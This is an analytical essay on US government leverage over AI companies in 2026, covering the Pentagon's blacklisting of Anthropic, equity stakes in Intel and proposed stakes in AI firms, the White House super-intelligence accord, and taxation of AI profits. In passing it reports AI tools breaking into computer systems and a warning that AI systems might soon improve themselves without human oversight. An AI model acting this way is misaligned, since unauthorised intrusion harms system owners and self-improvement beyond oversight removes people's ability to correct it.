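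The Act gives owners less protection than procurement law does. Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the ordinary court review of agency action, and much of Lin's ruling rested on that kind of review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but a court might not decide it before the model is out of date. The June controls lasted 18 days, while Lin took 17 days from the start of the lawsuit to issue a temporary order and more than five months to reach a final ruling.

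The government also had a say in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first limited to approved partners. A company can restrict its own customers without a legal order, so an arrangement like this can require only the company's consent. That consent may not be freely given when the same government can impose export controls. These interventions match one of the early steps in the Cairo Review's account of soft nationalization. They also resemble China's practice of withholding permission without proving an offence, though the American controls were brief and China's rules on AI services are permanent.

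### A vendor's veto or punishment of a critic

The administration presented the dispute as a question of who commands the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. The America First Policy Institute, a research group close to the administration, makes this case more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

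A strong argument for the contract clause is that a commander should not have to wonder whether a supplier's terms allow an operation already under way. Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them for permission if it needed an exception in an emergency. Hegseth also required every AI supplier to accept the clause, so he did not invent it to punish Anthropic.

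Concern about the chain of command is a much weaker argument for the measures that followed. In March Lin pointed out that the department "could just stop using Claude" if that was the concern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Excluding Claude from contractors' military work has a plausible purpose, because a weapons maker might otherwise depend on a model that the department had rejected. But forbidding those contractors to use Claude in unrelated work does not protect weapons. That ban makes far more sense as a punishment, and so does announcing it on social media before the formal process was complete.

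The government's later conduct also makes it hard to believe that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur. In April senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, which was good at finding security flaws in software. The military also used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The military may have had no replacement ready, but that would explain its wartime use of Claude better than it explains the discussions about Mythos.

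Other AI owners benefited from Anthropic's exclusion. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. The government was therefore restraining one group of AI owners while giving valuable business to their competitors. This doesn't show that the competitors caused the dispute, and employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But owners watching the dispute would learn that the government rewards cooperation, and cooperation between the government and AI companies could develop into state-firm fusion.

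The dispute was partly about protecting Americans from surveillance, yet ordinary citizens had little control over the result. Anthropic's restriction was a term in a private contract, and its managers could have dropped it in return for a better deal. The department promised only to obey the law, and Amodei complained that the law had not kept up with AI. Congress could settle the question for every supplier by limiting how the government uses AI to monitor Americans, and the limit would apply even if the government built its own models.

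### How far the courts limited the state

Lin's first order came 27 days after Trump's announcement, and the Supreme Court took 55 days to rule on Truman's steel seizure. But Yukos had lost its main oilfields and gone bankrupt years before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in its case. A company still in business can benefit from a court order in its favour, as Anthropic did when agencies had to stop carrying out Trump's ban.

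However, the courts did not make the Pentagon buy Claude, and could not reasonably have done so. The D.C. Circuit also refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges are likely to reason the same way in later disputes, because AI companies are most useful to a government in wartime, when the harm to any one of them will usually look small by comparison.

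Congress's choice of words mattered at least as much as the judges' independence. Truman lost because no law supported him. Hegseth lost where he had no law or only a narrow one, and won where Congress had used the broad terms "any person" and "manipulate". A government with several overlapping laws can also try each of them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government needed to win only once to put contractors that rely on Claude at risk.

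### What the blacklisting cost Anthropic

Most of the expected damage to Anthropic came from the government's power to frighten its other customers. The Pentagon's own contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of restrictions could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 and between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers.

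In response, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. In September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's claim that the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has verified that figure, and Anthropic had an interest in making the harm look large.

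Anthropic's total revenue nevertheless grew, and the government cited April and June reports of this growth as evidence that the label had done little damage. Lin gave the reports little weight because her order was already protecting the company by then. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute, so the publicity may have brought in some customers while the label drove others away. Growth in total revenue can't show how much faster Anthropic would have grown without the label.

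Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest sum any company had raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the military ban eight weeks earlier, so investors knew about it when they bought the shares. The listing is good evidence that an AI company can prosper without the Pentagon, but no evidence that one could survive Hegseth's ban on all dealings with military suppliers, which Lin blocked within weeks. Those suppliers include many of the largest American companies, among them the cloud companies whose computers Anthropic needs to run Claude.

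The day after the listing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained that it was "maybe not the day to be on CNBC". Anthropic's shares had closed at $97.17 on their first day and traded at about $87.63 before the market opened on the second. Freedom Bunker reports that they were already falling when Michael spoke.

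## Government shares in AI companies and other forms of public ownership

Six months before the Pentagon threatened to blacklist Anthropic, the Commerce Department pressed Intel to hand over about a tenth of its shares, and Intel agreed. Since then the American government has acquired or announced stakes in dozens of companies, and politicians and AI executives have proposed that the public own part of OpenAI and its competitors. Shares could give citizens a claim on profits that AI owners would otherwise keep, but they could also give officials a financial reason to protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

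### How the government got a tenth of Intel

By 2025 the chipmaker Intel had fallen far behind Nvidia in AI and badly needed money. The government had awarded it up to $11 billion, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, but had paid only about $2.2 billion by March 2025. The Trump administration held back the rest. In August Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his investments in Chinese technology firms. Tan met Trump on 11 August, and Trump later said he had suggested at the meeting that the United States should get 10% of Intel.

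A week later, a Commerce Department lawyer offered to release the money in return for the shares. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes board papers from a shareholder lawsuit. In those papers, the lawyer warns Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer also told Intel its board needed to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers. The board approved the deal within days.

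Richard Paisner, the shareholder who sued, calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that there was some negotiation and that the deal made the remaining grants available immediately, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?* Stan (2026) reports in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* that a judge will hear the case on 10 December.

The government received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of Intel, for $8.9 billion, about $20.50 a share. The stake is passive. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* notes that it came with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy a further 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories.

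Trump announced that the country had "paid nothing" for the shares. This is nearly right, because Intel received only money it had already won, though sooner than it otherwise would have. The cost fell on Intel's other shareholders, whose ownership of the company dropped from 100% to about 90%. But by April 2026 the government's stake was worth $36 billion, a paper gain of $27 billion, so the other shareholders had also become much richer. It is hard to tell how much of their gain came from the deal.

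The administration has also taken a share of sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD, a competing chip designer, agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for permission to export them. Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel* reports that in December the government asked for 25% on Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip. It would collect this share of sales whether or not Nvidia made a profit. The officials who judge whether a chip is too dangerous to sell to China therefore now raise money by approving the sale. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the legal basis for these payments is doubtful. Paisner has sued Nvidia's directors as well, and the company's lawyers say it only confirmed that it would follow federal regulations.

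By December 2026 the administration had taken or announced stakes in 41 companies, many of them in minerals and energy. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* reports that 15 of these deals had closed, four had closed in part, and 22 had only been announced.

### The proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 2 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, like Norway's. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the proposal as a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares rather than cash. The fund would vote the shares, put representatives on company boards and pay dividends to the public.

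Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025 and outlined a public wealth fund in April 2026. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a July Financial Times report that he wanted each leading AI company to contribute 5%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts OpenAI's own donation at 1% to 5%.

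Trump's idea is vaguer. On 5 June he said that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the AI companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that officials had by then held preliminary talks with executives about voluntary share transfers, perhaps to pay dividends to every household.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over whole companies, but only after they fail. The government would split each company in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, which Congress would oversee. Its computing centres would become local or regional utilities, like public water and power companies, with strict rules on what they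 could charge.

| Proposal | Public share | How the government gets it | Votes | Use of the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders's bill | 50% | Tax payable in shares | Yes, with board seats | Dividends to the public |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | 1–5% | Donation | Not settled | Returns to citizens |
| Trump's "partnership" | Not stated | Voluntary transfer | Not stated | Possibly dividends to households |
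| Nationalizing failed companies | 100% | Takeover after a market collapse | Full public control | Public service instead of profit |

By early December, none of these plans had given the public a share of OpenAI or Anthropic. Congress has not passed the Sanders bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will control the next Congress, so Sanders may find more support if he reintroduces the bill, but Trump could still veto it. Altman's 5% idea is still under discussion.

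Trump said on 24 November that it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that Nvidia has received no grants like Intel's that officials could convert into shares. The condition for Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan has not been met either, since investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares in November.

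### What a stake in OpenAI would be worth to each American

At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A 50% stake would be worth $625 billion, or about $1,840 each.

The larger figure assumes that the public ends up with half of the company, which depends on how OpenAI pays the tax. If OpenAI has 100 shares and issues 50 new ones to the fund, the fund owns 50 out of 150, which is only a third. To own half, the fund needs 100 new shares. The figure also assumes that the tax leaves the company's total value unchanged. The value would probably fall, because investors who had just lost half of their holdings would worry about a second tax.

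A shareholder gets cash only when the company pays a dividend or someone buys the shares. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Lichtenberg. If OpenAI one day earned $50 billion a year and paid half of it to shareholders, a 5% stake would bring in $1.25 billion a year, or less than $4 per American. A 50% stake would bring in about $37 per American.

The fund could sell shares instead, but it would have to do so slowly. Anthropic's record listing raised $81.3 billion, and selling $625 billion of OpenAI shares would require almost eight times as much from buyers. Each sale would also reduce the public's voting power. If the fund followed Norway's guideline and withdrew about 3% of its value a year, it could pay each American about $5.50 a year from the smaller stake or $55 from the larger one.

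These sums could not replace a wage. They would matter more if AI owners came to receive a large part of national income, the situation the proposals are meant for. If OpenAI became ten times as valuable, half of it would be worth about $18,400 per person.

Lichtenberg objects that a government stake in companies that lose so much money is "a bailout in a blazer". This objection would be fair if the government bought the shares. A fund that receives them free puts no taxpayers' money at risk at first, though officials might later spend some to keep the companies alive.

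### Arguments for and against public shares

Supporters argue that the public deserves some of the gains from a technology that may put many people out of work. Shares suit this purpose because their value rises with the company's, so the public's stake would grow if AI made owners as rich as some people expect. Trump added the political argument that people would like AI better if they profited from it.

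Owners might see a small donation as insurance against a larger tax. Giving up 5% of the company would cost OpenAI's shareholders $62.5 billion, a tenth of what they would lose under the senator's tax. They would gain from the donation if they expected it to reduce the chance of that tax by more than ten percentage points. Altman's offer may still be sincere, but this is a reason to ask what the government would give up in return.

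Bernie Sanders also wants control, so that the government can block decisions that would harm Americans. Half of the votes would allow this, but the fund's managers would cast them. If the president appointed those managers, he would gain the kind of power that Fox's opponents feared from the East India Company commissioners in 1783. Citizens would control the fund only if the law protected its managers from the president and made them answer to someone else.

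A government may not need shares to influence a company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a technology executive who US officials allege was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang says he does not believe she was. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says* reports that Trump urged the directors to take Huang back, and that they did so unanimously on 23 November after senior officials assured them that his return posed no security risk. The government owned no Nvidia shares, but Nvidia needs its permission to sell advanced chips to China. This seems to fit Milhaupt and Zheng's point about China, that control of a company depends less on owning it than on the company's need for official favour.

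The most common objection is that a regulator should not profit from what it regulates. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that does so to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would get a military contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. The East India Company's payments to the Treasury created a similar conflict, because the government received less money if the company's dividend fell.

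But a government already profits from every company it taxes. Federal corporate tax takes 21% of taxable profits, a larger claim on income than a 5% stake. The tax causes less trouble because it applies to competitors equally, so officials gain nothing by moving business from one to another. Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the leading companies would have some of the same advantage, but it would still give officials a reason to protect those companies from newcomers and free models that anyone can download.

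Critics also fear political favours. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) quotes two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein and Jodi Vittori, who warned that an American wealth fund could become "a source of graft to reward Trump's friends". Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments, but he would still know that a federal purchase could raise the price of his shares. Trump's officials have acquired the government's stakes without approval from Congress, which did approve its bank stakes in 2008.

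David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until this year, thinks public stakes would speed up a gradual takeover. He argues that the government and the companies are already merging, and that ownership would produce a "central government AI" that could watch Americans and withhold benefits from people who misbehaved. This is a serious worry about accountability, but a government could do most of these things through contracts with private companies, and Sacks gives no reason to think private ownership would prevent it. Norway has owned much of its oil industry for half a century without such results, though the comparison is limited because oil is much less useful than AI for surveillance.

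Other countries are trying different forms of public ownership. Canada has invested C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* reports that some experts criticized the deal's opaque terms. The investment strengthens a private owner rather than restraining it. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories, which give citizens an alternative to private models without taking property from anyone. These laboratories have far less money than OpenAI, so they do little to limit its power.

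### Soft nationalization and a full takeover

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued that the US government would want more control over AI companies as their products became important to national security. They expected officials to combine measures short of a takeover, such as security rules, export controls and oversight of management, and to add more when they saw a need. They thought a complete takeover unlikely because it would be expensive, legally difficult and bad for innovation.

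Much of what Cheng and Katzke describe has happened. On 2 June Trump asked companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release, and later that month the Commerce Department reportedly put two Anthropic models under export controls for 18 days. But the review is voluntary, and the controls were brief. Cheng and Katzke's account also implies that officials choose measures to meet security needs. Trump's campaign to restore Huang does not fit this well, because other officials were raising security concerns about Huang. Trump's government has intervened often, but without any evident plan.

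A full takeover would face two problems, money and staff. The government would owe the owners fair compensation, and at November's price OpenAI alone would cost about a quarter of a year's federal revenue. The Sanders bill avoids compensation by calling the transfer a tax, but the owners would certainly challenge that in court. The companies would be much cheaper if the government waited for them to collapse, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest.

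Keeping the staff after a seizure would be harder. Existing models would keep working for some time if enough engineers stayed to run them, but training a better model requires the researchers. Schneier and Sanders themselves say that a model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, and they estimate that open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. A laboratory that lost its researchers could therefore fall behind free alternatives within a year.

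In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had. After the directors dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back five days later. American law gives the government no easy way to keep such people from leaving, since it cannot restrict engineers' travel merely because they are useful, as China does.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone unhappy with it leave. Ordinary federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000, while leading AI researchers earn millions. The comparison with national laboratories is also of limited help, because contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's laboratories, and their scientists are not civil servants. The plan is more realistic after a collapse, when fewer private employers would be hiring, although Google and Meta could still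 pay well out of their advertising income. The government would probably have to pay close to the market price for expertise, as Saudi Arabia did with Aramco's former owners.

Researchers would lose this power if AI could do their work. Anthropic warned in June that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. If that happens, whoever holds the model and the computers could carry on without the people who built them, and seizure would become much more attractive to a government.

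### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The companies promised internal controls on what their models can do, a team to monitor them, outside auditors and an independent committee of the board to check the results. They also agreed to work to stop their AI tools from breaking into computer systems, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools had recently done.

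Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that it appears to have no legal force, and that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI even though some industry leaders have asked for it.

On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic.

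The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI's risks but discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but named no penalty.

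Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards in place. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date, according to the White House text quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

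### Restraint, partnership or fusion

The accord is a weak restraint on AI owners because each company hires its own auditor and its own directors judge whether it has complied. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to enforce the accord in part, since the agency can act against companies that deceive consumers and has treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could bring a similar case against a company that publicly promised an audit and never held one, but this would be a new use of the law.

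The administration's own term, "partnership", fits the accord fairly well, except that partners can normally refuse each other. Intel's directors did not think they could refuse. Anthropic did refuse the Pentagon, and it is now supposed to report its failures to the official who wanted it blacklisted. Companies may therefore find it harder to decline a request from the Force than its voluntary form suggests.

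State-firm fusion would require shared income, staff and aims. Officials and owners already share an aim, since Trump gave the Force the task of keeping America ahead in AI. They also share some staff. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and Michael was chief business officer at Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Their past jobs are weak evidence of fusion on their own, because a government that wants to understand technology companies has to hire people who have worked in them.

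The government shares income most with the chip companies. The Treasury gains when Intel's shares rise and when Nvidia sells to China. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the government no shares so far. A stake in either would add shared income, the part of fusion between the state and AI companies that is still mostly missing. That fusion would still be unequal, because the government has shown that it can do far more harm to a company than it would suffer in return.

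Congress could still act as a check on both. Sections of a Senate defence bill would let the Pentagon buy stakes in mineral and battery suppliers until 2037, but would also require it to give the defence committees the unredacted terms of its past investments within 30 days. DeHaven expects Democrats to investigate the stakes when they take control of Congress in January. Until they do, the public has little way to find out what officials promised in return for the shares.

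## Taxing AI companies and their owners

Taxes could give the public part of the profits from AI without making the government a shareholder in companies it regulates. But American taxes fall mainly on wages, which may shrink as AI takes over more work, and the people who would gain from this shift are hard to tax. Much of their wealth is in shares they have not sold, and they can move away or spend heavily on elections. In November 2026 California voters rejected a tax aimed at this kind of wealth.

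### How automation reduces tax revenue

The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) gives federal revenue for the first seven months of the fiscal year, from October 2025 to April 2026.

| Source | Revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | $1,760 billion | 53% |
| Payroll taxes | $1,071 billion | 32% |
| Corporate income taxes | $197 billion | 6% |
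| Customs duties | $190 billion | 6% |
| Other | $102 billion | 3% |

Employers and other payers withheld about two thirds of this revenue, mostly from wages. Corporate tax raises much less, and by the end of June it was down 24% on the year before despite the AI boom, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). One likely reason is a 2025 law that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment and domestic research immediately, which benefits those buying new chips for data centres.

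Suppose AI lets American companies stop paying $1 trillion a year in wages, roughly 4% of national income, and the money becomes profit. Federal income and payroll taxes take about a quarter of what employers spend on labour, so those wages brought in about $250 billion in tax. The headline tax rate on corporate profits is 21%, but after deductions companies pay closer to 10%. Shareholders then pay tax on any dividends, at an average rate assumed in the table to be 15%.

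| What happens to the $1 trillion | Federal revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay it as wages | $250 billion | |
| Companies pay 21% tax and distribute the rest | $329 billion | +$79 billion |
| Companies pay 10% tax and distribute a third of the rest | $145 billion | −$105 billion |
| Companies pay 10% tax and keep the rest | $100 billion | −$150 billion |
| Companies owe nothing after deducting new equipment, and keep everything | $0 | −$250 billion |

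The third case is probably the most realistic, and would reduce federal revenue by about 2%. The second case shows that the headline tax rates on profits are high enough to replace the lost taxes on wages. The government loses money because companies can deduct so much and shareholders can postpone their tax. When a company keeps its profits, its shares usually rise in value, but the owners owe no income tax on this gain until they sell. If they die first, their heirs never owe income tax on it. OpenAI's valuation rose by almost $400 billion between March and November 2026, and most of that gain is still untaxed.

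Automation should also make the economy larger, which the example leaves out. In the third case the government collects 14.5% of the new profits, so AI would have to turn $1 trillion of wages into about $1.7 trillion of profits to bring in the same revenue.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate how growth from automation would affect government budgets in the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but government deficits rise by nearly 1% of the economy. Almost all of the rise in deficits occurs because a larger share of income goes to capital, which is taxed less than labour.

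This result depends on what people expect from public services. If voters want better schools and hospitals as they grow richer, spending on them does not fall as a share of the economy, and nothing makes up for the lost taxes. If governments hold services at their old level, deficits fall by 1.5% of the economy. Services could grow by 7.3% without raising the deficit, but households would want 11.3%. The model also assumes everyone who loses a job finds another, so it leaves out any rise in unemployment benefits.

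In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider an economy in which machines can do essentially all valuable work. They derive that a government can collect at most *s* / (1 + *es*) of output by taxing wages, where *s* is labour's share of output and *e* measures how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls. With *e* at 0.5 and labour receiving two thirds of output, the limit is 50%. If labour's share falls to a tenth, the limit is 9.5%, and reaching it would take a 95% tax on wages. American governments at all levels now collect about 25% of output, so to keep collecting that much they would have to tax something besides wages.

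### What each tax can reach

Korinek and Lockwood separate the normal return on an investment, the minimum investors need to make it, from rent, which is any return above that. Suppose companies will build a data centre only if it returns at least 8% a year after tax. Before tax, one company would earn 20% because few rivals can match its model, and another would earn 10%. A 50% tax on all profit would leave them with 10% and 5%, so only the first would build. A 50% tax on profit above 8% would leave them with 14% and 9%, so both would build.

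A tax on rent therefore suits AI companies well if a few of them come to dominate their market. Norway's oil tax works in much the same way, as did the American excess-profits tax of 1917. But officials have to decide what counts as a normal return. An investor who backed ten AI companies and lost everything on nine might need an enormous profit on the tenth to break even. A fair tax would also refund part of the losses, and OpenAI's losses alone would make that expensive at first.

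Another proposal is to tax computing power or tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models process and that companies use to price their services. Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing computing power for now because it would discourage investment. They would tax tokens only when a consumer buys the service, much like a value-added tax. If an accounting firm paid a token tax, it would raise its fees, and its clients would then pass on the higher cost. If the firm's use is exempt, the government can still tax the finished product.

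Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, objects that a tax on AI use would drive customers to foreign models and require the government to monitor how people use AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites his objection in discussing this year's proposals. A country can tax foreign companies' sales to its residents, which weakens his point about foreign models, though it could not easily tax someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home.

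Electricity is easier to measure because utilities already meter it, though meters can't separate power used for AI from power used for ordinary web searches. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' power use. Companies may avoid such a tax by building in another state. Faivre and Cen think these taxes could make companies pay for harm to their neighbours and also fund AI regulators, who struggle to hire experts. They add that the Senate can pass a tax bill with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 votes. The president can still veto the bill.

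None of these options reaches an owner's personal fortune directly. To compare taxes that might, imagine an AI company worth $500 billion, with $50 billion of capital and $10 billion in taxable profit. Its founder owns a fifth of the shares. The company pays no dividend, and he sells no shares or other assets and lives on $100 million a year borrowed against his stake. The table shows what each tax would cost him if the government imposed only that tax, counting a fifth of the company's tax as his.

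| Tax | Cost to the founder | Share of his $100 billion stake |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | $0 | 0% |
| Consumption tax of 25% | $25 million a year | 0.03% |
| Corporate tax of 21% | $420 million a year | 0.4% |
| Tax of 50% on profit above an 8% return | $600 million a year | 0.6% |
| One-time wealth tax of 5% | $5 billion | 5% |

Korinek and Lockwood favour the consumption tax as labour's share declines. A constant 25% tax on spending is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth, since $100 then buys only $80 worth of goods. It does not penalize saving, and it does the least damage to investment. Replacing all American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5%. Korinek and Lockwood set out to answer how to raise money, and their argument is good for that purpose. But the founder in the example would keep his shares and votes, and a consumption tax would not normally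 cover his campaign donations, so it would do very little to limit his political power.

A one-time wealth tax would take much more from him, and he might have to sell shares to pay it. In theory it need not discourage investment either, because it falls on existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood still reject it as impractical. Owners may see it as expropriation, and they have no reason to believe a government's promise never to repeat it.

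The alternatives include windfall clauses, in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. These cost owners nothing until such profits arrive, so they may agree to one now, but someone would have to enforce the promise against a company that had become extremely powerful. Bernie Sanders's levy, payable in shares, would take a claim on future profits immediately. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, as *Public finance in the age of AI*, the Brookings Institution's page for the paper, discloses. Anthropic had no say in the analysis.)

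### Whether taxes on profit reduce investment

Political scientist Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) gives the classic account of why elected governments hesitate to tax owners. Governments need companies to invest, because unemployment and falling revenue lose elections, but in a market economy they cannot order a company to build a factory, so they have to offer inducements. If a new tax makes each of a thousand projects slightly less attractive, some companies will cancel theirs, people will lose their jobs, and officials will learn to be careful about taxing owners, even if the owners never conspire or lobby. Lindblom later compared the market to a prison that punishes reform automatically.

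The theory of structural dependence on capital predicts that governments will be cautious about taxing owners, but it does not show how large a tax they could impose before investment fell. In their 1988 article *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein found that a government could tax profits heavily without reducing investment, as long as it taxed only the profits that owners took out to consume.

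Suppose an owner can invest $100 of profit and receive $110 next year. With no tax, he gives up $100 of spending now for $110 later. With a permanent 50% tax on whatever he takes out, he gives up $50 now for $55 later. His return is 10% in both cases, so he has the same reason to invest.

The result changes if the owner expects the tax to begin next year. Because there is no tax yet, investing means giving up $100 of spending now and receiving only $55 later, so he will take the money out before the tax begins. Investment therefore falls between the time owners begin to expect a tax and the time it takes effect. Democracies are particularly exposed because they usually debate a new tax for months before adopting it.

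Now that companies can deduct the cost of equipment immediately, the American corporate tax is closer to the kind that Przeworski and Wallerstein consider harmless to investment. It therefore probably does little to discourage new data centres, but it also collects little while companies are building them. Lindblom's argument is stronger where owners can move their capital elsewhere, a possibility that the basic model leaves out.

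### Moving profits and people

An AI company can move its profits more easily than its data centres. It can assign the rights to a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then pay that subsidiary to use the model. About 140 countries and territories agreed in 2021 to limit such arrangements with a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals. If a company books $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, it pays $500 million there. Its home country can then collect the $1 billion needed to reach 15%, and other countries can collect it if the home country does not.

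In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt companies with American parents from the rules that let other countries collect the missing tax. The Trump administration had demanded the exemption, arguing that the United States has its own minimum taxes. American companies still owe any minimum tax charged by the country where they book the profit, so the system still discourages the lowest tax rates. But it leaves the taxation of American AI companies largely to the US government.

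Bastani and colleagues find that if foreigners own the new machines, automation can raise a country's deficit even when its government keeps public services at their old level, because the income goes abroad. A country that imports AI could tax the foreign companies' sales, but the American government may retaliate. Canada cancelled its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The home government's coercive power protected the companies' owners, as it had protected oil companies in Iran.

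Owners themselves cannot easily escape American federal tax. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and it taxes many rich people who give up citizenship as if they had sold everything they own. But Congress may have to divide a federal wealth tax among the states by population, the rule the Supreme Court used to strike down the income tax of 1894. States are freer to tax wealth because that rule does not apply to them, but owners can leave a state more easily than they can escape federal tax, for example by moving from California to Nevada.

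### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion. The union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West proposed it to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut. About 200 people would have had to pay the tax, which excluded real estate and retirement accounts, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *5 tax measures are on the California ballot* (2026). Ninety percent of the money would have gone to healthcare and the rest to education and food assistance.

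The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion, while the state's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated "tens of billions". The union's figure implies $2 trillion of taxable wealth, or an average of $10 billion per taxpayer. A few technology founders own much of this wealth, so the revenue depended heavily on where they lived.

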